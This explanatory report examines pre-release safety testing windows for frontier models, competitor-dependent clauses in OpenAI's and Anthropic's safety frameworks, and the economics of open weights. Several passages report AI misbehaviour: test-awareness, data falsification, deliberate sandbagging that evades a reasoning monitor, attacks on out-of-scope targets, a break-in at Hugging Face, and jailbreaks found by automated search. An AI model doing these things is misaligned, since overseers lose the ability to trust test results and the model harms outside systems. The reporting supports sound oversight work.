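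OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also replied that no standard required the extra training and that it documented its methods openly.

Comparing six months with a few days exaggerates the change, because six months was the length of GPT-4's whole testing campaign, while a few days was how long some individual testers had with o3. OpenAI never said how long any one expert could use GPT-4. METR had two to three weeks with o3 and o4-mini, which suggests that OpenAI gave some testers more time than others.

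Following the same evaluator over time is more informative. METR had less than a week with o1-preview in 2024 and a week with GPT-4.5, but three weeks with GPT-5. SecureBio's review time rose from 8 days with GPT-5.5 to almost three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's access to Anthropic's models shrank from 8 days with Opus 4.5 to 3 working days with Opus 4.6 and then, reportedly, to none with Mythos 5.1. Review periods have been short since late 2024, but they have not steadily shrunk across the industry.

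In July 2026, some testers nevertheless told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* doesn't link these complaints to particular models, so they may concern launches for which nobody has published dates.

### What a few days rule out

Apollo received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second two days later. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. It decided that it could not responsibly give an opinion and made no formal assessment, though it had not found the model unsafe. Anthropic released the model on February 5 without an assessment from Apollo.

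A standard test may not be enough if the model recognises it as a test, because the model may then behave differently in real use. Apollo faced this problem with GPT-6 Astra, which it had for three days. Astra's written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41 percent of samples at the second-highest effort level that OpenAI reports for this test, and in 51 percent at the highest. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed in so short a time were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. To get better evidence, evaluators have to build more realistic scenarios and check whether the model still recognises them as tests, which takes longer than running an existing test.

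Rare behaviour is another difficulty. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra helped with simulated research and falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, a rate of 0.17 percent. With only 100 runs, the chance of seeing even one such case would have been

1 − (1 − 0.0017)^100 ≈ 0.16

or about one in six. It takes roughly 1,760 runs to reach a 95 percent chance. Apollo could do 10,000 because OpenAI let it send requests at a high rate for two of its three days. Many evaluators lack such access. They told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with other testers and quickly hit its usage limits. For them, a higher limit could be worth more than an extra week.

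Some tests are also slow because the tasks are long. When OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a web browser, it took 29 hours to succeed and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. An evaluator with three days could run many such attempts at once, but would have little time to study the results and try again. AISI could not complete its tests of whether monitoring systems catch Astra when it carries out tasks with tools, and warned that limited testing time had made its analysis less thorough.

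As models improve, a review window of fixed length covers less of what they can do, because they can complete longer tasks, which take more time to write and check. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR put this at about 30 minutes for GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 six months later.

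Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, using serious software flaws that nobody had published. Canal's team would have to buy these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten tasks could cost up to $1 million before anyone ran the test.

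A quick test also measures a model's ability only if the model is trying its best. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When Astra was also told to hide this, a monitor that read its reasoning detected fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes. OpenAI concluded that it could probably not catch such underperformance reliably. The experiment gives no evidence that Astra would do this without instructions, but a low score after a few days of testing can't rule it out.

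### Time to repair what testers find

A short test can still be useful if the developer has time to act on it. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and delivered its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's external filters switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help getting around the screening meant to stop people from obtaining dangerous biological material. Earlier models had usually refused in this situation. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. The variants with all their safeguards had refused throughout, so the released product would have had some protection even without the fix.

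In this case OpenAI had 18 days between the first findings and the launch. It had six days between METR's preliminary results on GPT-5 and that model's launch, and METR finished testing o1-preview only three days before OpenAI released it. Three days may be enough to adjust a filter, but probably not to retrain a model and test it again. An early preliminary report can therefore do more for safety than a longer evaluation that ends just before the launch.

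Some evaluators want to start testing much earlier. METR noted in the GPT-4.5 system card that testing a fully trained model provides only limited assurances, and suggested testing during development. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argued in July 2026 that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. A week earlier, OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test, the kind of incident that more review time just before a launch would not prevent.

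### Shorter gaps between releases

A fixed testing period takes up more of the schedule when releases come closer together. OpenAI launched GPT-4o 14 months after GPT-4, with updates to GPT-4 in between. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 appeared between April and November 2026, a little over two months apart on average. There were 73 days between Anthropic's releases of Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. These gaps are consistent with the release rates Zhang and colleagues found.

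Twenty working days is 28 calendar days, more than a third of a 75-day cycle. Testing for that long does not have to delay a launch by 28 days if outside evaluators start on an early checkpoint. SecureBio's experience with GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that such tests can stay relevant to the final product if evaluators also get the updated version before they write their final report.

Frequent releases could also justify shorter testing periods. If each version differs only slightly from the last, evaluators can reuse their old tests and focus on what has changed. AEF-1's figure of 20 days applies to substantially novel systems, and a minor update may need less time.

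This argument is weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI classed as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. AISI estimated that, without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems with a time horizon of 31 minutes, compared with under 4 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still had only three days. GPT-6.2 Astra was a smaller step, and SecureBio's tests showed no clear jump in biological capability. Its early variant had still lost a safeguard, so a small gain in capability doesn't guarantee that everything else has stayed the same.

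### Tests that outsiders do not see

The table covers outside testing, which is only part of a safety review. OpenAI ran automated tests throughout the training of GPT-4.5 and again on the version it launched. For Astra, it ran an automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. One part of that search would have taken a single standard AI chip an estimated 200,000 hours, or almost 23 years. The search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI added defences against them. Calendar days are a poor measure of this kind of work, and OpenAI reasonably says that automation lets it test faster.

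Automated scores still need people to check them. One of OpenAI's biology tests required models to identify the proteins that bind to a target, without giving the number of correct answers. When OpenAI analysed the transcripts, it found that some interim checkpoints had inferred the number from a variable name in the test's setup. This was one reason it retired the test.

Outside reviewers also test different situations. In one of OpenAI's own tests, Astra had to solve extremely hard hacking tasks with a tempting but forbidden target within reach, and it never attacked that target. AISI built a different simulation, in which earlier attempts at a hacking task had failed and the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly. All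 the targets were simulated, and Astra often suspected this. AISI could not tell whether the suspicion had affected Astra's behaviour, and was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the system card on launch day.

OpenAI's right to approve what evaluators publish affects how much the public learns from their work. METR disclosed that it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its report on GPT-5. According to contract extracts that OpenAI published, the contract's terms are also confidential, so an evaluator may need permission to reveal how long its access lasted.

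Results can also appear long after a launch. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) came out on December 1, almost three months after the release of GPT-6 Astra. It reports that both Astra models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI may have known this earlier, but a firm choosing a model in September could not have read the report.

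### Is competition responsible?

The most direct evidence comes from people who told the Financial Times that OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with its rivals. They were in a position to know, but they were anonymous and described one company in the spring of 2025. The shorter gaps between releases are consistent with their account, but could also be the result of models improving faster, and the table includes too few launches to distinguish between the two explanations.

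The cluster of frontier releases in November 2025 allows a rough check of whether rival launches shorten safety reviews. METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks, and AISI had Claude Opus 4.5 for 8 days, slightly longer than it had Sonnet 4.5 in September. In this small sample, reviewers did not get less time when rivals released models close together. However, developers may have set the review periods before they knew their rivals' release dates, and general pressure to release quickly would affect reviews in quiet months too.

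Developers may also limit access for security reasons. Every outside account gives thieves one more route to an unreleased model, and the tests themselves can cause harm. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after an incident during AISI's testing that it partly blamed on failures in security controls.

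That pause, or politics, might explain why AISI reportedly got no early access to Mythos 5.1. The US temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 in June, and ITPro reported fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers. But AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though Anthropic had limited that model to selected US organisations, so the restrictions can't be the whole explanation. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, down from roughly 80 percent for its predecessor. If the reports are right, AISI had no chance to check that improvement before the launch.

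Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blames the short windows on evaluations being voluntary. Companies choose whether to let evaluators in, Chan told Axios, and "you have to stay on their good side." An evaluator that insists on four weeks risks being refused access next time. Competition may make a developer hurry, but so can a marketing date or a shortage of staff, and under a voluntary system evaluators have little power to get more time, whatever the reason for the rush.

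## What do developers change when a rival releases a model?

A developer under pressure from a rival can launch sooner or lower the standard a model must meet before launch. Companies rarely publish their internal schedules, so most evidence about dates comes from employees who talk to reporters anonymously. Standards are easier to check because OpenAI and Anthropic have both published what they may do if their competitors are less careful.

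### Launch dates

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives wanted to launch before the conference and gave safety staff nine days for their tests. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* repeats an unnamed source's claim that OpenAI sent invitations to the launch party before the safety team had run its tests. "We basically failed at the process," the source said. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

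These accounts describe a fixed launch date that the tests had to meet, and do not show that OpenAI moved the launch forward. Outside experts seem to have had access to GPT-4o for about two and a half months, so the complaint is probably about the last round of testing by OpenAI's own staff. The timing of the two events is public record, but the claims about the motive, the nine days and the party invitations all come from anonymous sources.

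OpenAI acted before its rival with GPT-4o, but in December 2025 it was reacting to Gemini 3, which Google had released two weeks earlier to strong reviews. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. According to press reports on the memo, Altman wanted the company to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, and postponed work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

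OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.2, on December 11. The Verge, citing unnamed sources, had reported that the company planned to release it later in the month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that GPT-5.2 had been in development for many months and that the code red was not the reason it came out that week. The memo is good evidence that OpenAI moved people and delayed other products, but whether the code red brought the launch forward is disputed. The reported contents of the memo concerned products rather than tests, and taking engineers off advertising does not shorten a safety review.

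### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical one creates a new kind of threat without precedent. OpenAI needs sufficient safeguards before it releases a High model and, as with GPT-6 Astra, even earlier for a Critical one. But if another developer develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires for that capability. It may do this only if it:

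- has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

The last condition is meant "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", but critics expected the clause to start one. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the company, who concluded that competitive pressure, not safety, governs its decisions. That goes further than the text, under which OpenAI may not lower its safety standards to a rival's level. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions.

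A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. Before each release that the framework covers, an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The group considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already pose, so it could judge a set of safeguards sufficient partly because a competitor's are weaker. The four conditions do not apply here, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal such a judgment.

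The clause still appears to be in force. In May 2026 OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union, but it also kept the older Preparedness Framework. California's law requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish under it, so using the exception in the Preparedness Framework would not free OpenAI from the newer document, which allows it to release a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. In August OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, but it does not seem to have published a new version. OpenAI would have to announce any use of the exception, and it does not seem to have used it.

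### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause if necessary, regardless of what its competitors did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) retained the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels.

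Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two differ most for AI that could do the work of top research teams. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such AI make a strong argument that even users backed by a powerful state could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans are to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and test its models' behaviour systematically. It expects to lead the industry but does not guarantee that models this advanced will be safe.

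Two kinds of publication partly replace the old promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments" but will grade itself against. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report explaining what dangers its models pose, what protections are in place and whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic aims to have outsiders review these reports. Unlike OpenAI's external evaluators, these reviewers can publish criticism freely as long as they don't reveal confidential information. The policy gives them no power to stop a release.

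Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead", a remark also quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. He argued that stopping alone would not help anyone. According to Anthropic's policy, if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

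In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on arguments that it judged reasonable itself. He still preferred that Anthropic withdraw the commitments openly rather than break them quietly later or change the policy just before a release that needed the change.

The new policy contains some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. The first two in this table apply to highly capable models, which Anthropic roughly defines as models that could achieve two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

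| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model like Anthropic's | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors at this level can make such an argument | Protections at least as good overall as theirs | Yes, until it matches them |
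| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out the situation that worries people most, in which a careless competitor is level with Anthropic or just behind. In that situation, Anthropic has not committed to any delay beyond its own plans. A rival's launch can suddenly create this situation. If Anthropic is holding back a model because it has a clear lead, and another company releases an equally capable one with weak protections, Anthropic is no longer committed to waiting.

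Anthropic's approach also differs from OpenAI's when nobody knows how careful a competitor is. OpenAI keeps its normal safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival's are weaker. Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence that it is far ahead or that all its close competitors are careful. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell, and in that case it is free to proceed. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

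### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025. It recommended some protections for the whole industry, but warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted them too.

Meta took competitors into account when defining danger. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the frameworks of twelve companies, Meta set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If attackers can already get the same help from another company's model, a new Meta model may not uniquely enable the attack, so Meta could place it below the critical threshold without invoking any exception.

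METR lists xAI among the nine companies with conditions for halting a release, but not among the eight with conditions for halting development. xAI has never promised to stop training, so it needs no exception to continue. The eight still include Anthropic because METR made the comparison before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

### How much does one company's restraint achieve?

The argument for these clauses is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to what already exists. Suppose one company offers a model that helps anyone plan a cyberattack, and a second company has an equally capable model with strong filters. An attacker whom the second company turns away can use the first company's model instead, so the filters prevent few attacks while still costing money and frustrating legitimate customers.

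OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it introduced in 2026 for training, tests and internal use increases the computing power needed for the work it covers by roughly 20 percent. A competitor without such monitoring could use that computing power to serve customers or develop its next model.

The argument is strongest when the two models are close substitutes for an attacker. If the second model is better at planning attacks, or much cheaper, its filters still prevent harm. The filters also become useful again if the first company hosts its model and later fixes it.

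It is much weaker for harm that a model causes by itself. Suppose two models each have an independent 1 percent chance per year of escaping their developer's control and doing serious damage. With one model in use the risk is 1 percent, and with both it is 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 percent. The second developer can remove almost half of the risk by holding its model back, however careless the first one is. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, better containment at OpenAI would have prevented the damage regardless of what its competitors were doing.

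Anthropic's case against pausing rests more on the influence it expects to have by staying at the frontier than on marginal risk. Even if its pause would remove a real risk, Anthropic could judge that the lost influence outweighs the benefit. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, and every developer has a commercial reason to view its own influence favourably.

### One exception can trigger the next

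If several developers adopt such clauses, one company's exception can give the next company grounds for its own. In an invented example, three developers each receive 1,000 dangerous requests a month and at first block 95 percent of them.

| Step | A blocks | B blocks | C blocks | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 95% | 95% | 95% | 150 |
| C releases a model with weak filters | 95% | 95% | 60% | 500 |
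| B cites C and relaxes its filters | 95% | 70% | 60% | 750 |
| A cites B and C and relaxes its own | 75% | 70% | 60% | 950 |

Together, A and B have almost doubled the number of dangerous answers since C's release, though each can say that it is still more protective than the company it is responding to.

OpenAI's condition on overall risk could stop this at B, whose change adds 250 answers. B would reply that the people it used to turn away were getting their answers from C anyway. The real increase is small if that is true, but if many of them would have given up, B fails the condition and A can't cite B's example. A's change also looks less serious than it would have at the start, because 200 extra answers are 27 percent of 750 but 133 percent of the original 150. To prevent a series of small steps from adding up to a large one, each developer would have to measure the increase from the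 level before C's release.

Each company must stay more protective than its rival, which limits how far the chain can go. C cannot use the same clause to cut its filters again, because A and B are both stricter than C. If all three keep to the rule, nobody falls below 60 percent. In practice, they may disagree about who is stricter. One company may count only refused requests while another also counts the accounts it bans afterwards, and each could sincerely believe its protection is stronger.

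Requiring rigorous confirmation could even prevent the first step, in which B relaxes its filters. B can send test requests to C's model, but it cannot see C's internal monitoring or how quickly C bans abusive users. Public acknowledgement of B's decision gives customers and governments a chance to object, but it also gives A the confirmation it needs to follow.

Under a policy like Anthropic's, the chain can be shorter. Suppose A has promised to delay until it matches its competitors, as long as all of them are careful. Once C weakens its protections, that condition no longer holds, and A may go ahead even if B has changed nothing.

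Developers may still pause when they have given themselves the freedom to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Nine months earlier, it had given up its unconditional promise to stop when necessary.

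However, OpenAI's clause has no expiry date. If C repaired its filters in the example, the clause would not explicitly require B to restore its own. A and B would each have a commercial reason to wait for the other to restore its filters first.

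## Why would a company give away a model it paid to train?

A developer that publishes a model's weights lets other firms use an expensive product for free, and can't undo the release. It can still benefit financially if a popular free model increases sales of its other products, or if it could not have charged much for the model anyway.

### What a free model can do for its developer

Few firms own servers that can run a large model, so a developer can give away the weights and charge for hosting. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, give the example of Alibaba, which publishes the weights of its Qwen models and charges deployers that run them on its cloud service. IBM does the same with its Granite models. But other companies can host the same models. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) names seven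 other companies that offered API access to that model on the day Meta published its weights. A developer that relies on hosting income therefore has to run its model better or more cheaply than other hosts do, or restrict those hosts through the licence.

Free models also help companies that sell chips. Suppose a deployer can spend $100,000 a year on a model and the machines to run it. If the model costs $40,000, the deployer has $60,000 left for machines. If the model is free, it can spend all $100,000 on machines. Economists call such products complements, meaning that when one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other.

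Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, publishes its own models and campaigns for open weights. It is a fairly safe inference from Nvidia's business that it does this to sell chips, but the company gives other reasons. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that 24 other organisations also signed, argues that open weights widen access, increase competition, protect customers from lock-in and help defenders find security flaws.

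A free model can also hurt a rival. If hosting companies sell access to a free model for $1 per million words, a rival with an equally good model can't charge $3 for long. A rival that relies on API fees may lose most of its income, while a company that earns its money from advertising loses little. Companies seldom describe this as their aim, but Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came close in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an open letter from July 2024. He wrote that publishing the Llama models would not undercut Meta's revenue as it would for closed developers, because Meta did not make its money by selling access to models.

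On an earnings call in February 2024, Zuckerberg had given investors several other reasons. Outside programmers find flaws in an open model and make it cheaper to run. If many companies build on it, it can become an industry standard, and Meta can then easily adopt what they invent. Openness also helps with hiring, because researchers like to work on systems that many people will use.

Outside help can arrive quickly. When Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, in August 2026, Hugging Face (2026) and Meta had support for it ready in several widely used programs the same day. Xu and colleagues cite a count of more than 150,000 published adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba gains from these only if they contain ideas it can use or bring it customers.

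Open weights can also reach customers who will not use a foreign company's API. A bank, for example, can run a foreign model on its own machines and keep its data there. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI laboratory, expects developers in China to use the model. Such users may never pay Meta, but the tools they write for its models can still help its ecosystem.

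Kitson also points to a legal advantage. The EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risks. Muse Glimmer, which has a permissive licence, seems more likely to qualify than the much larger Muse Spark Open, whose licence includes commercial terms.

### Fees, openness and experience

Several of these motives depend on deployers staying with a model family after they adopt it. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues examine whether openness helps to keep them. They consider an incumbent developer and one deployer over two periods, with a rival developer arriving in the second.

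In the first period, the incumbent chooses a high or a low fee, w, for each unit of use, and a degree of openness, η. Openness here covers everything that makes a model easier to adapt: downloadable weights, documentation, tools, stable interfaces and a permissive licence. The deployer then decides how good to make its product. A product of quality Q gets Q units of use, and each unit brings in revenue of θ. Adapting the model to reach that quality costs

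cQ² / (1 + η)

where c sets the general level of costs. The deployer improves its product until the next unit of quality would cost as much as it earns, which gives

Q = (1 + η)(θ − w) / 2c

A lower fee and greater openness therefore both lead to a better product and more use.

In the second period, the rival offers an equally capable model at the low fee, and the incumbent has to match that fee to keep the deployer. Both developers now choose maximum openness, because no later competitor can take advantage of it. The deployer's choice therefore depends on two effects of the first period:

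- Experience makes the incumbent's model cheaper to adapt. The deployer has learned where the model fails and how to instruct it. This divides the cost of staying by 1 + kQ₁, where Q₁ is first-period use and k is the strength of learning tied to that model family.
- The incumbent's earlier openness makes the rival's model cheaper to adapt. Published tools and technical details let the deployer reuse parts of its data processing and testing when it moves. This divides the cost of switching by 1 + η₁, where η₁ is the incumbent's openness in the first period.

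The deployer stays if kQ₁ is at least as large as η₁. The incumbent can respond in three ways:

- **Harvest:** charge the high fee with full openness, earn as much as possible now and let the deployer leave.
- **Defend:** charge the high fee but restrict openness just enough to keep the deployer.
- **Dominate:** charge the low fee to encourage use. The extra experience lets the incumbent be more open than under Defend and still keep the deployer.

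In one of the paper's examples, θ is 5, c is 1, the two fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and openness can be at most 1.5. The formulas then give these profits for the incumbent over both periods:

| Strength of learning (k) | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Best strategy | First-period openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | Harvest | 1.50 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | Defend | 0.33 |
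| 0.23 | 7.81 | 8.33 | 8.16 | Defend | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | Dominate | 1.29 |

When learning is weak, the incumbent does better by staying fully open and accepting that the deployer will leave. To keep the deployer, it would have to close its model almost completely. At k = 0.10, openness would have to fall from 1.50 to 0.14, which would cut first-period use by more than half.

Above k = 0.19, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile, and openness drops sharply. At k = 0.20, Defend earns 4.17 in the first period, much less than Harvest's 7.81, but another 3.75 in the second. As learning gets stronger, experience ties the deployer more closely to the incumbent, so the incumbent can open up a little and still keep the deployer.

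Above k = 0.24, the incumbent earns more if it also cuts the fee. At k = 0.25, it earns only 2.57 in the first period under Dominate, but the low fee leads to so much use that it earns 6.43 in the second. Openness jumps to 1.29 because the deployer now has enough experience to stay, even though the rival's model has become easier to adopt.

### What keeps the deployer

Taken alone, openness makes it easier for deployers to leave. This result goes against the idea that a developer can lock them in by giving its model away. Openness does increase experience, because an easier model gets more use, but at k = 0.25 and the low fee, one more unit of openness raises kQ₁ by only 0.56 while raising η₁ by 1.

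When openness is 1.29, the fee determines whether the deployer stays. At the high fee, kQ₁ is only 0.71, so the deployer switches to the rival. The low fee raises kQ₁ to 1.29, just enough to keep the deployer. A developer that wants to retain deployers therefore needs them to use its model heavily and to learn things that don't apply to other models. Free weights can encourage heavy use because they cost nothing to try, but they also give deployers material they can take elsewhere.

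The analysis has only one deployer, so it leaves out network effects. If thousands of firms adopt a free model and write tools that work only with it, openness could keep deployers in a way the analysis doesn't capture. The analysis also assumes that the two developers' models are equally capable. A rival with a much better model could attract the deployer regardless of what the deployer had learned.

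A more serious difficulty is the assumption that the incumbent controls the price of its model even when the model is fully open. In practice, a deployer that can download the weights can run them itself or find a cheaper host. This affects Harvest most, because it combines full openness with the high fee. Without a restrictive licence or a hosting service that others can't match, a company in that position would earn less than 7.81 and have a stronger reason to keep its weights private.

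### When an openness requirement backfires

Xu and colleagues also consider what would happen if a government required full openness in the first period. An incumbent that would have chosen Harvest changes nothing. One that would have chosen Defend keeps its high fee but has to open its model, which benefits society. One that would have chosen Dominate can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to offer a low fee and charges more. If the harm from the higher fee exceeds the later gain from easier switching, they call the result an openness trap.

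The example above shows this at k = 0.26. Welfare here means the profits of both developers and the deployer, plus the benefit to users:

| | First-period fee | First-period use | Second-period use | First-period welfare | Second-period welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 0.5 | 5.42 | 13.55 | 29.6 | 129.1 |
| Full openness required | 2.5 | 3.13 | 14.06 | 16.6 | 137.5 |

The incumbent would have chosen openness of 1.41 without the requirement, so it adds little openness. But it makes the fee five times as high, and first-period use falls by more than 40 percent. Society loses 13.0 in the first period and gains 8.4 in the second.

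At k = 0.25, the same requirement would be beneficial, because the later gain of 19.5 exceeds the first-period loss of 10.8. In this example, the trap exists only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top third of the range in which the incumbent chooses Dominate. The trap is a reason to check how developers would change their prices, but it is a weak argument against openness requirements in general.

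The trap can also disappear if deployers can take their experience with them. Suppose everything a deployer learns from the incumbent's model is equally useful with the rival's. Any openness would then lead the deployer to choose the rival, so the incumbent could keep the deployer only by closing its model completely. At k = 0.26, closing the model would earn the incumbent at most about 6.9, compared with 7.8 from Harvest. The incumbent would therefore choose full openness and the high fee even without the requirement, so the requirement would change nothing.

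How much experience with one model carries over to another probably varies by product. A firm with a standard set of tests can run them on any model, while a coding assistant may depend on instructions that its engineers spent months adjusting to how one model responds. Xu and colleagues suggest measuring this by giving teams different amounts of practice with one model, then having them adapt both that model and a rival's to the same quality. The work that practice saved on the rival's model would show how much of the experience carries over.

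The effect of disclosure also depends on who receives the information. If a developer gives technical details only to a regulator, deployers can't use them to move to a rival, so the incumbent may keep its low fee. Xu and colleagues don't claim that confidential disclosure would be better overall, because it also gives deployers less help.

### Meta's change of course

Meta, the best-known American company to give away its models, has changed its policy twice since 2025. It published Llama weights from 2023 through 2025. In July 2025 Zuckerberg became more cautious, citing the risk from superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*.

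Llama had disappointed many in the industry. Meta hired a new research team, formed Meta Superintelligence Labs and began to prioritise proprietary models it could charge for, according to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026).

The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without its weights. It ran in Meta's own apps, and selected partners could try it through an API. Fortune (2026) observed that this made it more proprietary than rivals' paid models, which any programmer could use. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

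In August, Zuckerberg announced a partial return to open weights. Meta released Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer, and promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) linked the timing to the new laboratory being in operation. Meta released the weights of that version, Muse Spark Open, on October 15, but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. According to Kitson, Wang explained that, for security and performance reasons, Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology.

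Zuckerberg's reasons from 2024 help to explain part of this:

| Reason for publishing Llama in 2024 | Meta's situation in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Selling access to models was not its business | It has an API and a coding assistant, Muse Code |
| It did not want to depend on a rival's closed model | It has its own models, whether or not it publishes them |
| Rivals would soon have similar models, so publication gave little away | This still applies to Muse Spark, which trails the leaders |
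| Outsiders would improve the models and build tools for them | This still applies to the models it publishes |
| Openness would attract researchers | It hired a new team while turning towards closed models |

The first row changed most and best explains the closure in April. Once Meta planned to charge for its models, free copies could compete with its own service. Protecting a technical lead is a less convincing explanation, since Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* reported in August that Muse Spark still performed worse than the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on coding, reasoning and writing.

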